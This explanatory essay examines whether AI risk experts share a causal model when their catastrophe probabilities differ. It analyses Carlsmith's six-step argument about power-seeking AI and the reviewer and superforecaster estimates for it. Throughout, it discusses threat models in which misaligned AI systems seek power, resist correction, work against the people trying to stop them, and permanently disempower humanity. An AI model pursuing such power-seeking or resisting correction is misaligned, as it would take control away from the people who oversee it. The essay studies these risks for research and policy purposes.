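# Whether AI risk experts share a causal model when their probabilities differ

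## What it means to agree on a causal model but not on its probabilities

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it ends in catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This estimate is nicknamed p(doom), and experts disagree widely about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

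Suppose two people both think that a catastrophe would require companies to build very capable AI systems, those systems to pursue goals nobody intended, and humans to fail to stop them. One thinks each step is likely and the other thinks each is unlikely. They share a causal model but disagree about its probabilities. Now suppose instead that one of them thinks the main danger is terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, and that the AI's own goals matter little. They would then disagree about what causes a catastrophe, even if they gave the same probability of one.

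A causal model is a set of factors or events, drawn as nodes, and the influences between them, drawn as arrows called links. A link from one node to another, such as "AI systems seek power", means that the first affects the second. A parameter is a number attached to a node or link, usually a conditional probability (the probability of one event given that another has happened). People have a parametric disagreement when they accept the same nodes and links, and the same account of how the causes work together, but attach different numbers. If they differ about anything else in the model, the disagreement is structural.

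AI risk experts whose disagreement is purely parametric can agree on what to measure, because a better estimate of any step would affect both of their totals, and on where someone could intervene to lower the risk. If they disagree structurally, an experiment that looks decisive to one side may look irrelevant to the other. The computer scientists Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) start from this problem in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*: a policymaker choosing an intervention needs to know what her advisers think causes what, and she can't learn that from their probabilities alone.

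### The expert side of a comparison with the public

The question also matters to anyone who wants to explain AI risk to the public or find out what the public already believes about it. A standard method for this, the mental-models approach to risk communication, begins with a diagram of what experts know. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the method in the 1990s, and *Risk Communication* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2002) sets it out as a do-it-yourself procedure. Once the communicator has drawn the expert diagram, an interviewer asks lay people open-ended questions that follow its topics but let them talk in their own terms. A questionnaire given to a larger sample then shows how common the beliefs from the interviews are. The communicator writes a brochure or other message to address the gaps and mistakes in lay people's beliefs, tests it on readers, and revises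 it.

The expert diagram is an influence diagram, which decision analysts invented to summarize uncertain decisions. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) describe it as a set of nodes for the factors that affect an outcome, with an arrow wherever knowing one factor should change one's prediction of another. Their example is an arrow from a person's age to severe COVID-19. Strictly, such an arrow represents prediction, which is weaker than causation. A falling barometer, for example, helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it. In a causal model, an arrow has the stronger meaning that changing the first factor may change the second.

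According to *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* (2012), a chapter in the online edition of *Risk Communication*, the information in an expert diagram "need not reside in the mind of any one expert", and drawing the diagram can force experts to think systematically about their own field. The researcher then uses the diagram as a reference model and compares lay people's beliefs with it.

In interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, people assumed that it would contaminate a home for years, like toxic waste, when in fact it is easy to remedy. They were missing the diagram's link from repair work to lower exposure. The comparison can also reveal factors that experts have missed. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report a study in Kenya on a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses, where the experts had not known that shoppers avoided treated meat because they feared the chemicals.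 In such cases, the researcher adds the missing factor to the expert diagram.

The effectiveness of the resulting messages is less certain than the method's reputation suggests. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches made in 2014, found more than 100 papers that applied the approach, but only 12 that tested a finished message against a control. All 12 reported some benefit, and five used random assignment. The review also states the approach's underlying assumption that the expert model is technically more accurate than the public's.

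It is reasonable to assume that experts share a causal model of radon, since physicists do not dispute how the gas enters a basement. For AI catastrophe, it is hard to know which expert's diagram to use. If LeCun, Hinton and Yudkowsky would accept the same causal diagram but assign different probabilities, that diagram can serve as the reference model without any probabilities. If they would not accept the same diagram, a lay person who seems to be missing a link may simply agree with a different expert.

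### Five levels of agreement

Alrajeh and colleagues ask when a policymaker can merge several experts' models into one. The experts must agree on much more than a list of causes. The paper's conditions for merging, together with the fact that people can use the same word to mean different things, suggest five levels at which two models can match or differ.

The lowest level of agreement is on the nodes and their definitions. Growiec and Prettner define an AI takeover as the point when AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. They expect this partly because firms will voluntarily hand decisions over to AI to cut costs. Someone who uses "takeover" only for a violent seizure of power might give it a 2% probability, while someone using the broader definition gives it 50%, and both might expect the same future. Definitions of "doom" also vary. Growiec and Prettner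 point out that the estimates people quote usually concern extinction within this century, while their own formula also counts permanent disempowerment.

Agreeing on a causal model also means agreeing on its links. Alrajeh and colleagues draw an arrow from X to Y if changing X would change Y for at least one fixed setting of all the other variables. Experts still disagree about which links meet this weak condition. Many people who worry about AI accept instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and power. They would draw an arrow from "the AI has an open-ended goal" to "the AI seeks power". Somebody who thinks that machines will seek power only if their training happens to reward it would replace that arrow with one from the training to "the AI seeks power".

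Experts can draw different causal links without disagreeing. Friedenberg and Halpern (2020), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, show how to combine models that differ because the experts focused on different parts of the problem. For example, an economist might draw an arrow straight from competition between companies to an AI takeover, while an engineer might put "the company skips its safety tests" in between. The engineer's model is more detailed, but the two may not disagree about anything.

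Two people can also draw the same link but disagree about its sign, that is, whether the first factor raises or lowers the chance of the second. Growiec and Prettner want much more spending on AI safety research because they think it lowers the risk, so they would give that link a negative sign. A critic could give it a positive sign, answering that the same research raises the risk because it makes AI systems more obedient and so easier to sell, which brings powerful systems to market sooner.

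The fourth level is how causes combine, which a diagram of nodes and arrows does not show. Alrajeh and colleagues use an old example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so stopping Suzy would not save the bottle. If it took both rocks to break the bottle, stopping Suzy would save it, yet the diagram would have the same two arrows pointing at the bottle. An outcome is conjunctive if it needs all of its conditions and disjunctive if any one of them is enough.

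Growiec and Prettner give two reasons to expect an AI takeover. Competition pushes people to hand decisions to machines, and the machines seek power for themselves. If either is enough on its own, competition would still lead to a takeover even if engineers built AI that didn't seek power. Building such AI would remove the danger only if a takeover requires both.

The fifth level is the first to involve probabilities. Two experts who agree on the first four levels may still disagree about how likely it is that an AI that has taken over has goals at odds with human welfare, with one saying 10% and the other 90%.

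Most research on how to question experts has dealt with this last level. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021) contrasts fifty years of work on getting careful numbers from experts with the casual way modelers still choose structures, usually alone and by habit. In one of its cases, Cawson and colleagues brought fire specialists together and had separate groups draw diagrams of what drives fire in Australia's wet eucalypt forests. One group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate, and placing the diagrams side by side made it possible to see which nodes and arrows they shared. Cawson and colleagues considered this comparison a main benefit of the exercise, more useful than pushing the groups to a consensus.

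### The same total from different diagrams

It would be convenient if one could skip the drawing and read agreement off the totals. Two small calculations show why this fails.

Two experts can share a causal model and still reach very different probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose both think a catastrophe requires the same three steps. One gives each step a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier steps have happened, so the total is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. The other gives each step 0.1, for a total of 0.001, or 0.1%. Their totals differ by a factor of 729, although their estimates for each step differ by only a factor of nine.

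Suppose a third expert believes in a chain of three steps with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.35, which multiply to 0.07. A fourth expert believes in two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 3.6% and each sufficient on its own. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (0.964 × 0.964), also about 7%. These two experts would appear to agree in a survey. But if one step of the chain became impossible, the third expert would think the danger was over, whereas the fourth would still see a 3.6% chance of catastrophe after one of the two routes was closed.

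This kind of hollow agreement happens in practice. *Eliciting Model Structures* describes an exercise in which thirteen European research groups received the same data on fallout from the Chernobyl accident and estimated how much radioactive caesium had ended up in people's bodies. For 1989, one group wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil, which made its estimates too low. It also overestimated how much people differ from one another, and for the most heavily contaminated people the two mistakes cancelled out, so its estimate matched the measurements.

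Growiec and Prettner supply a worked version for AI, with four factors. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives within some period, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Let p₂ be the probability that such AI takes over, given that it arrives, and p₃ the probability that its goals are then misaligned, or incompatible with human flourishing. Finally, p₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals at the start is not corrigible, so that it will not correct those goals when circumstances change. Doom can come from bad goals at the outset or from good goals that go wrong later and stay wrong:

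p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The same formula can be written as p₁p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)], which makes the structure easier to see. Arrival and takeover are conjunctive, since doom needs both. After that the model is disjunctive, because either kind of failure is enough. Growiec and Prettner then choose values that reproduce the totals of well-known people, including these:

| Scenario in Growiec and Prettner | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
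|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |

The top three rows have similar totals despite nearly opposite probabilities. In "Machines of Loving Grace", humans will probably keep control, but would probably fare badly if they lost it. In "Grok Will Know Better", they will probably lose control and be fine. This difference affects how one would want to address the risk. If researchers could guarantee that an AI's goals were good at the outset, so that p₃ fell to zero, the total would drop by nearly half in the "Grok" row but by less than a quarter in the "Machines" row. Similar totals can therefore hide a large parametric disagreement as well as a structural one.

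These numbers are invented, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. They know of no expert who has estimated these four factors, and they caution against attributing the values to the people whose totals they match. The table shows how the factors could produce a total of 20%, but it is not evidence of how any expert reached that total.

### Why anyone can accept a chain of probabilities

The obvious remedy is to ask experts for the probability of each step as well as the total. Much of the debate about AI risk uses premise chains, which split an argument into steps and give each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones holding. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-step case for worrying about power-seeking AI is a prominent example. A worried expert and an unworried one can both fill in the six numbers without sharing a causal model, as a few lines of algebra show.

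Write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A. By the definition of conditional probability, for any two events,

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Now treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same rule to it and a third event C:

P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(C | A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B)

Repeating this step for any number of events gives the chain rule of probability. Its derivation requires no assumptions about causes. The rule holds for every set of events and, as Judea Pearl's textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* notes, in any order. Let A be rain in Geneva on 1 March 2040, B a cello-playing Swiss president that year, and C an AI catastrophe before the year is out. Even the most committed sceptic has to accept that the product of the three conditional probabilities is exactly the probability that all three events happen, whether one starts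 with the rain or with the catastrophe.

An expert who writes 5% next to a step has therefore agreed to estimate its probability, but may not think the step is part of how a catastrophe would come about. A premise chain contains no claim that a person could reject unless its author adds one, and there are two main ways to do that.

One is to claim that the listed steps cover most of the risk. The full probability of catastrophe is

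P(C) = P(A, B, C) + P(C without both A and B)

and the product of the steps gives only the first term. Anybody who offers the product as the chance of catastrophe is betting that the second term is small. Growiec and Prettner make such a bet when they assume that without a takeover AI poses no existential risk, and they are open about its limits: accidents and deliberate misuse lie outside their formula, so the true total should be higher. Someone whose main fear is an AI-designed pathogen could fill in p₁ to p₄ in good faith, get 1%, and still believe that the risk is 15%.

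The other is to leave arrows out. Pearl's chapter gives an example with five nodes: the season, rain, a sprinkler, a wet pavement and a slippery pavement. Arrows run from the season to the rain and the sprinkler, from both of these to the wet pavement, and from there to the slippery pavement. Drawing no arrow straight from the season to the slippery pavement amounts to claiming that once you know whether the pavement is wet, knowing the season doesn't help you predict whether it is slippery. Icy winters might refute that claim. If every pair of nodes has an arrow between them, the diagram is compatible with any probabilities, as *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) states more formally. Shachter makes the same point in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, where he calls a missing arrow a strong assertion and an arrow that is present a weak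 one, since it only allows for an influence.

A diagram of AI risk might have only two arrows, one from a race between companies to the release of untested systems, and one from untested systems to catastrophe. Someone who draws this diagram is claiming that the race does harm only through the lack of testing. An expert who thinks that racing also pushes governments towards war would add another arrow. The two then disagree about the causal structure, even if they give the same probability for every step in the original chain.

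Wrongly leaving a link out of a causal model can be expensive. Shachter describes a hidden assumption in the accepted model of bidding for contracts, published in 1956: that a company which knows its own bid can learn nothing about the contract's value from its rivals' bids. But winning suggests that everyone else thought the contract was worth less. Oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before analysts found the mistake in 1971.

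A causal model can also fail by including too much. When Cawson and colleagues merged their forest-fire diagrams into a single consensus diagram, almost every pair of themes ended up connected by an arrow. *Eliciting Model Structures* objects that a diagram like this is hard to test. The same could easily happen with AI risk. No expert would object to a diagram that included every arrow any expert had ever proposed, so agreement on it would tell us very little.

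Pearl's chapter shows that some arrows, such as the one between season and rain, can be reversed without changing which probabilities the diagram allows. So two experts could in principle agree on every conditional probability and still disagree about which event causes which.

### What would count as a shared structure

The best evidence on whether experts share a causal structure would be a diagram that each had drawn alone. Without those, one can look at what they would add, remove or reject in someone else's diagram. An expert who rewrites a step before giving it a probability disagrees about the nodes, while one who objects that the author left out an influence between steps disagrees about the links. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe by any route is especially useful, because an answer far above the product of the steps means that the expert sees most of the danger on other routes.

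Cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk, can help show whether experts disagree about a sign, meaning whether something raises or lowers the risk. If the same news would move a worried and an unworried expert's estimates in the same direction but by different amounts, this fits a parametric disagreement. If it would move them in opposite directions, they probably disagree about a sign. However, both may think that a minor AI disaster would frighten governments into acting and also start a scramble for military AI, and disagree only about which effect is stronger.

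Experts rarely state how they think causes combine, so this level is the easiest to miss. Asking what risk would remain if a particular step became impossible can reveal it. An expert who has a single chain in mind will say almost none, while one who has several routes in mind will name the others.

If an expert never mentions a cause, that is only weak evidence that they reject it. They may have been focused on something else, like the economist who left out the safety tests. Two experts can also agree on part of a causal diagram and disagree on the rest. When Alrajeh and colleagues applied their strictest standard of agreement to real cases from criminology and child protection, the experts' models often failed it. They then defined looser standards and a way to isolate the part of a diagram where two experts disagree, so that a policymaker can still merge the rest.

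## How reviewers and superforecasters rated the six steps of Carlsmith's argument

More than thirty people have estimated probabilities for the steps of one argument for AI catastrophe, so we can see at which steps their estimates differ. The argument comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

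Carlsmith limits his report to one kind of AI system, which he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands the world well enough to see what it would gain from having more power over people. This understanding separates the worry from ordinary accidents such as radioactive contamination, because an APS system with the wrong objectives might work against the people trying to stop it.

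The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
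| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Some of these premises are easy to misread. The incentives premise can be true even if nobody wants an AI that plans and understands power. If people will buy tables and you can only make flammable ones, you have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though your customers would prefer fireproof ones. The alignment difficulty premise compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy. It can be false even if safe systems are very hard to build, provided that the unsafe ones are so obviously unsafe that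 nobody wants to deploy them. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so people could survive one.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the incentives step because he thinks collections of narrow, specialized systems might perform most tasks. He expects an AI's objectives to be hard to control, but thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot and ordinary testing should expose many bad systems before release. He also expects many warning shots, meaning smaller AI-caused harms that alert people before a larger one, so a trillion-dollar failure would mean people had responded badly to them. Even a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of ending human control.

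The six numbers multiply to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that break one of the premises, for example if somebody builds APS systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. Catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as those in which AI empowers the wrong people, are outside the estimate altogether. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from 1% to 40%, and even his central guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, in a note that gives no new numbers for the premises, so one can't tell which of them had changed.

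### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked people to review a draft. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve reviewers whose comments are public. Two are anonymous, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. The other named reviewers have mostly worked on AI risk or forecasting, and one of them, Nate Soares, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. An economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it.

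The questionnaire asked reviewers for a probability for each premise, given the earlier ones, and then for their own rough probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises hold. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares instead used a three-step version of the argument, taken from the report's appendix, that drops the incentives premise and merges the last three premises into one.

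The "Product" column below multiplies each reviewer's numbers, and the last column gives the total the reviewer stated. A dash marks a missing answer.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% | >77% |
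| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
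| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% (five steps) | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. These people are not a representative sample of experts, so their average would mean little. In the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith explained that he had invited some of them because they held well-developed views opposed to his own, in one direction or the other, and that he had not prioritized mainstream machine-learning researchers. This is partly an advantage when looking for a shared causal model, because agreement on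 structure would mean more among people picked for disagreeing. Most of the reviews also date from 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the timelines column in particular reflects what people expected then.

### Where the low estimates come from

Because the steps multiply, a total can be low for many different reasons. Logarithms make it possible to divide up the gap between two totals, since they turn multiplication into addition. Take Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster with a product of 44%, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher with a product of 0.4%. Dividing Kokotajlo's number by Garfinkel's at each step gives

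2.57 × 1.13 × 5 × 1.8 × 3.17 × 1.31 ≈ 107

so the two products differ by a factor of about 107. The factor of 5 comes from alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo has 75% and Garfinkel 15%. Its share of the whole gap is ln 5 ÷ ln 107, or 1.61 ÷ 4.68, which is about 34%.

The table below does the same for four reviewers with low totals, each compared with Kokotajlo. A negative share means the reviewer gave that step a higher probability than Kokotajlo did.

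| Share of the gap with Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Aschenbrenner | Anonymous 1 | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 25% | −5% | 0% |
| Incentives | 3% | 3% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | 34% | 14% | −2% | 46% |
| High-impact failures | 13% | 7% | 74% | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 35% | 2% | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 6% | 15% | 11% | 0% |
| Kokotajlo's product divided by theirs | 107 | 84 | 19 | about 2 million |

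Leopold Aschenbrenner's total is close to Garfinkel's, but it comes mostly from doubts about disempowerment and timelines, and much less from alignment difficulty. Wallace's total is low largely because of timelines, which account for 63% of the gap with Kokotajlo over the five steps Wallace answered. Thorstad's timelines are almost the same as Kokotajlo's, so they contribute nothing to the two-million-fold gap between their totals.

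The anonymous engineer thought APS systems were more likely than Kokotajlo did, and that alignment was slightly more likely to be hard, but gave only a 10% chance that the resulting systems would do a trillion dollars of damage. If the engineer adopted Kokotajlo's 90% for that step, the engineer's total would rise from 2% to 20%. No single change would raise Garfinkel's total as much. Adopting Kokotajlo's number for alignment difficulty would bring it only to 2%.

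Soares's three-step estimate is easier to compare with Carlsmith's, because Carlsmith also gives probabilities for those three steps: 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The merged last step, that misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe once deployed, accounts for 55% of that gap, and timelines account for only about 9%.

The reviewers disagree about more than one number, so evidence that reassured one of them about AI risk might not move another. But these shares should not be relied on too heavily, because people can express the same doubt through different premises. Someone who trusts companies to notice when a system is dangerous could give alignment difficulty a lower probability, on the ground that unsafe systems won't look attractive to deploy, or could leave it high and lower the probability of high-impact failures. Garfinkel gave these two premises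 15% and 50%, which multiply to 7.5%. The anonymous engineer gave them 80% and 10%, which multiply to 8%. The two seem to disagree sharply in the table, but they would have seemed to agree if the form had merged the two premises into one.

### Products and stated totals

Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six steps, and eight of them stated an overall probability within a percentage point of the product. They may have trusted that result, or they may only have calculated and reported it. In the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that 0.4% was simply what the six numbers implied, and that it was surprisingly small. Without the steps, Garfinkel's guess at the time would have been closer to a couple of percent, about five times as high.

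Kokotajlo is the exception, with a product of 44% and a stated total of 65%. The difference is too large to be explained by rounding. Kokotajlo's estimates for the first three premises (timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty) multiply to 52%, so the chance that all six hold could not exceed 52% even if the last three were certain. Either the 65% includes catastrophes that could happen without all six premises holding, or Kokotajlo thinks the six estimates are too low when taken together.

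These explanations have different consequences for the causal model. If much of the danger lies outside the six steps, the six-step structure is incomplete. If people only underestimate each step when they consider the steps one at a time, the structure can stay, but the probabilities need to rise. Kokotajlo favors the second explanation in a comment under the reviews, writing that his "real" view is somewhat more pessimistic than the product of the steps, for reasons to do with the multiple-stage fallacy.

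Critics use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a bias that can arise when someone splits a prediction into many steps. Carlsmith warns his readers about it and describes two ways it might happen. First, people may not raise their later probabilities enough, because it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. For instance, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, institutions are probably responding badly, which also makes disempowerment more likely. Second, people may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. Soares illustrates the danger by saying that a three-step argument pushes totals towards 12.5% and a six-step one towards 1.5%, which is roughly what someone would get by answering 50% every time.

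Soares considered even 77% a bit too low, because he thought it did not fully correct for this bias and left out some probability of catastrophes that violate one of the conditions. Most of these were cases in which people unintentionally deploy a misaligned system that does not look attractive to deploy.

Carlsmith replied that some predictions really do require many things to go a certain way, such as a prediction that someone will be struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery. Forecasting this as a single event hides how much it requires. He also doubted that his premises miss many routes to a power-seeking catastrophe. As a check, he recalculates the total in his report with three steps and again gets about 5%. This is weak evidence against the bias, as he partly acknowledges by saying that he had grown used to thinking in six steps and had adjusted the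 numbers to be consistent.

The forecaster Eli Lifland is the only reviewer in the table who gave probabilities both for catastrophe through the six steps and for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. The first was 30%, which equals the product of Lifland's probabilities for the six steps, and the second was 35–40%. By those estimates, between a seventh and a quarter of the total risk comes from routes outside Carlsmith's argument.

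### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Good Judgment recruited 21 of them and classified ten as AI experts.

According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), 21 superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters joined. The final medians, from May 2023, therefore cover more people than the original 21.

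| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Larger group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

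The superforecasters put the risk at 1%, but their 2023 medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty are higher than Carlsmith's. Multiplied together, those three come to 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters were less worried about what would happen next, but their estimates through the fourth step are still close to Carlsmith's, with a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure compared with his 14%.

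Almost all of the difference comes from the last two steps. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance that failures on this scale would grow into permanent disempowerment, against Carlsmith's 40%. By the same logarithmic method, this step accounts for about 65% of the gap between the two products, and the catastrophe premise for another 27%. Between the two rounds, all six medians moved further from Carlsmith's numbers, although the people who joined may partly explain this.

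The superforecasters' median ratings for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their stated 1%. A gap like this can come from the multiple-stage fallacy, but it can also come from multiplying medians, even when no one has made a mistake. Suppose three people rate two steps. Ann gives 100% and 10%, Bob gives 10% and 100%, and Cat gives 10% to both. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But Ann's and Bob's ratings each multiply to 10%, so the median total is 10%. In the 2022 round, the product was higher than the median total, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%.

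The superforecasters' questionnaire had an extra question about this bias, which was whether the product of their numbers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The individual forecasts that Carlsmith released suggest most of them accepted the product as their overall probability. Seventeen of the 21 gave a single number for each of the six premises and for the total, and for thirteen of those the total roughly matches the product. Three gave a total higher than their product, and one gave a lower total (12%, against a product of 16%).

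Two of the higher totals are so far off that they may reflect a misreading. One forecaster's steps multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total is 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but the stated total is 15%. Both totals match the number the forecaster gave for disempowerment. These forecasts offer little support for a general downward bias, but they can't rule one out, because a forecaster who calculates the total from the steps hasn't estimated it directly.

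The medians also hide large differences within the group. Answers for high-impact failures ranged from 0.001% to 100%. Even among the ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, totals ranged from zero to 15%.

The superforecasters' 40% for the catastrophe premise should be read differently from their other estimates. Carlsmith remarks that whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is substantially a question of philosophy or ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer to forecasters. Two people could expect the same future, with AI systems permanently in charge, and disagree about how bad it would be. In a causal model, they would disagree about the definition of the last node. Without this premise, the superforecasters' probability of disempowerment is 0.5% and Carlsmith's is 5.4%, a factor of ten apart, while the products of all six premises differ by a factor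 of 25.

The exercise did not bring Carlsmith and the superforecasters much closer. He lowered his confidence somewhat, but found few of the written arguments persuasive and was unsure how well their record on short-range questions predicts their accuracy about 2070. He also suspected that much of the disagreement was about how to weigh various considerations, more than about which ones to consider. If he is right, the disagreement is mostly parametric. His impression is some evidence because he had read the reviews, but the reviewers were assessing his own argument and saw his considerations from the start.

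### Why six filled boxes are not a shared diagram

Anyone can accept a chain of conditional probabilities, so a completed form shows only that the respondent was willing to answer. Some respondents resisted the six-step format. Soares used three steps, Wallace left the catastrophe step blank, and the anonymous computer scientist gave no number for alignment difficulty. One superforecaster answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the answers for the published spreadsheet.

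Those who did answer may have interpreted the premises differently. Carlsmith says that his wording is too imprecise for a real forecasting contest and that people who disagree about a premise may have different things in mind. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist by then. These answers are compatible because the two terms have different definitions, but someone who treated them as the same node in a causal model would be wrong by a factor of two.

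A very low number can also make a structural objection hard to see. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%. An engineer who accepts that most goals would lead an AI to seek power, but is confident of being able to train the tendency away, could give the same number. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* instead raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to support instrumental convergence. One of the two results it concentrates on is by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the reviewer at the opposite end of the table. On Carlsmith's form, someone who doubts that having goals leads to seeking power can express that doubt only by giving a low probability.

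The worry about misaligned, power-seeking AI can also be divided naturally in other ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits it into different claims from Carlsmith's and includes a table that translates between the two sets. For example, it claims that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployed, which is not one of Carlsmith's six premises. If Good Judgment had sent the superforecasters that list instead, they would presumably have assigned probabilities to its claims just as readily.

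## Which steps and links the reviewers wanted to change

The reviewers' written comments are better evidence about causal structure than their probabilities are. Reviewers who filled in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* could object to the framing of the argument as well as give a probability for each step, and Carlsmith replied to many of their answers. Some reviewers objected to what a step means. Others objected that the six steps leave out a cause, or disagreed with a link between causes or the way the causes combine.

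### What the steps mean

The APS systems that Carlsmith worries about make plans in pursuit of objectives. Garfinkel was nervous about the word "objectives" because it leads readers to imagine a single-minded system. A couch potato who plays video games at home most days also makes plans and understands how power is useful. If we think of this person as a balance of objectives, each pursued as hard as possible, then building an AI couch potato sounds like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and balancing them so that it stays still. Garfinkel doubted that laziness depends on such a delicate balance.

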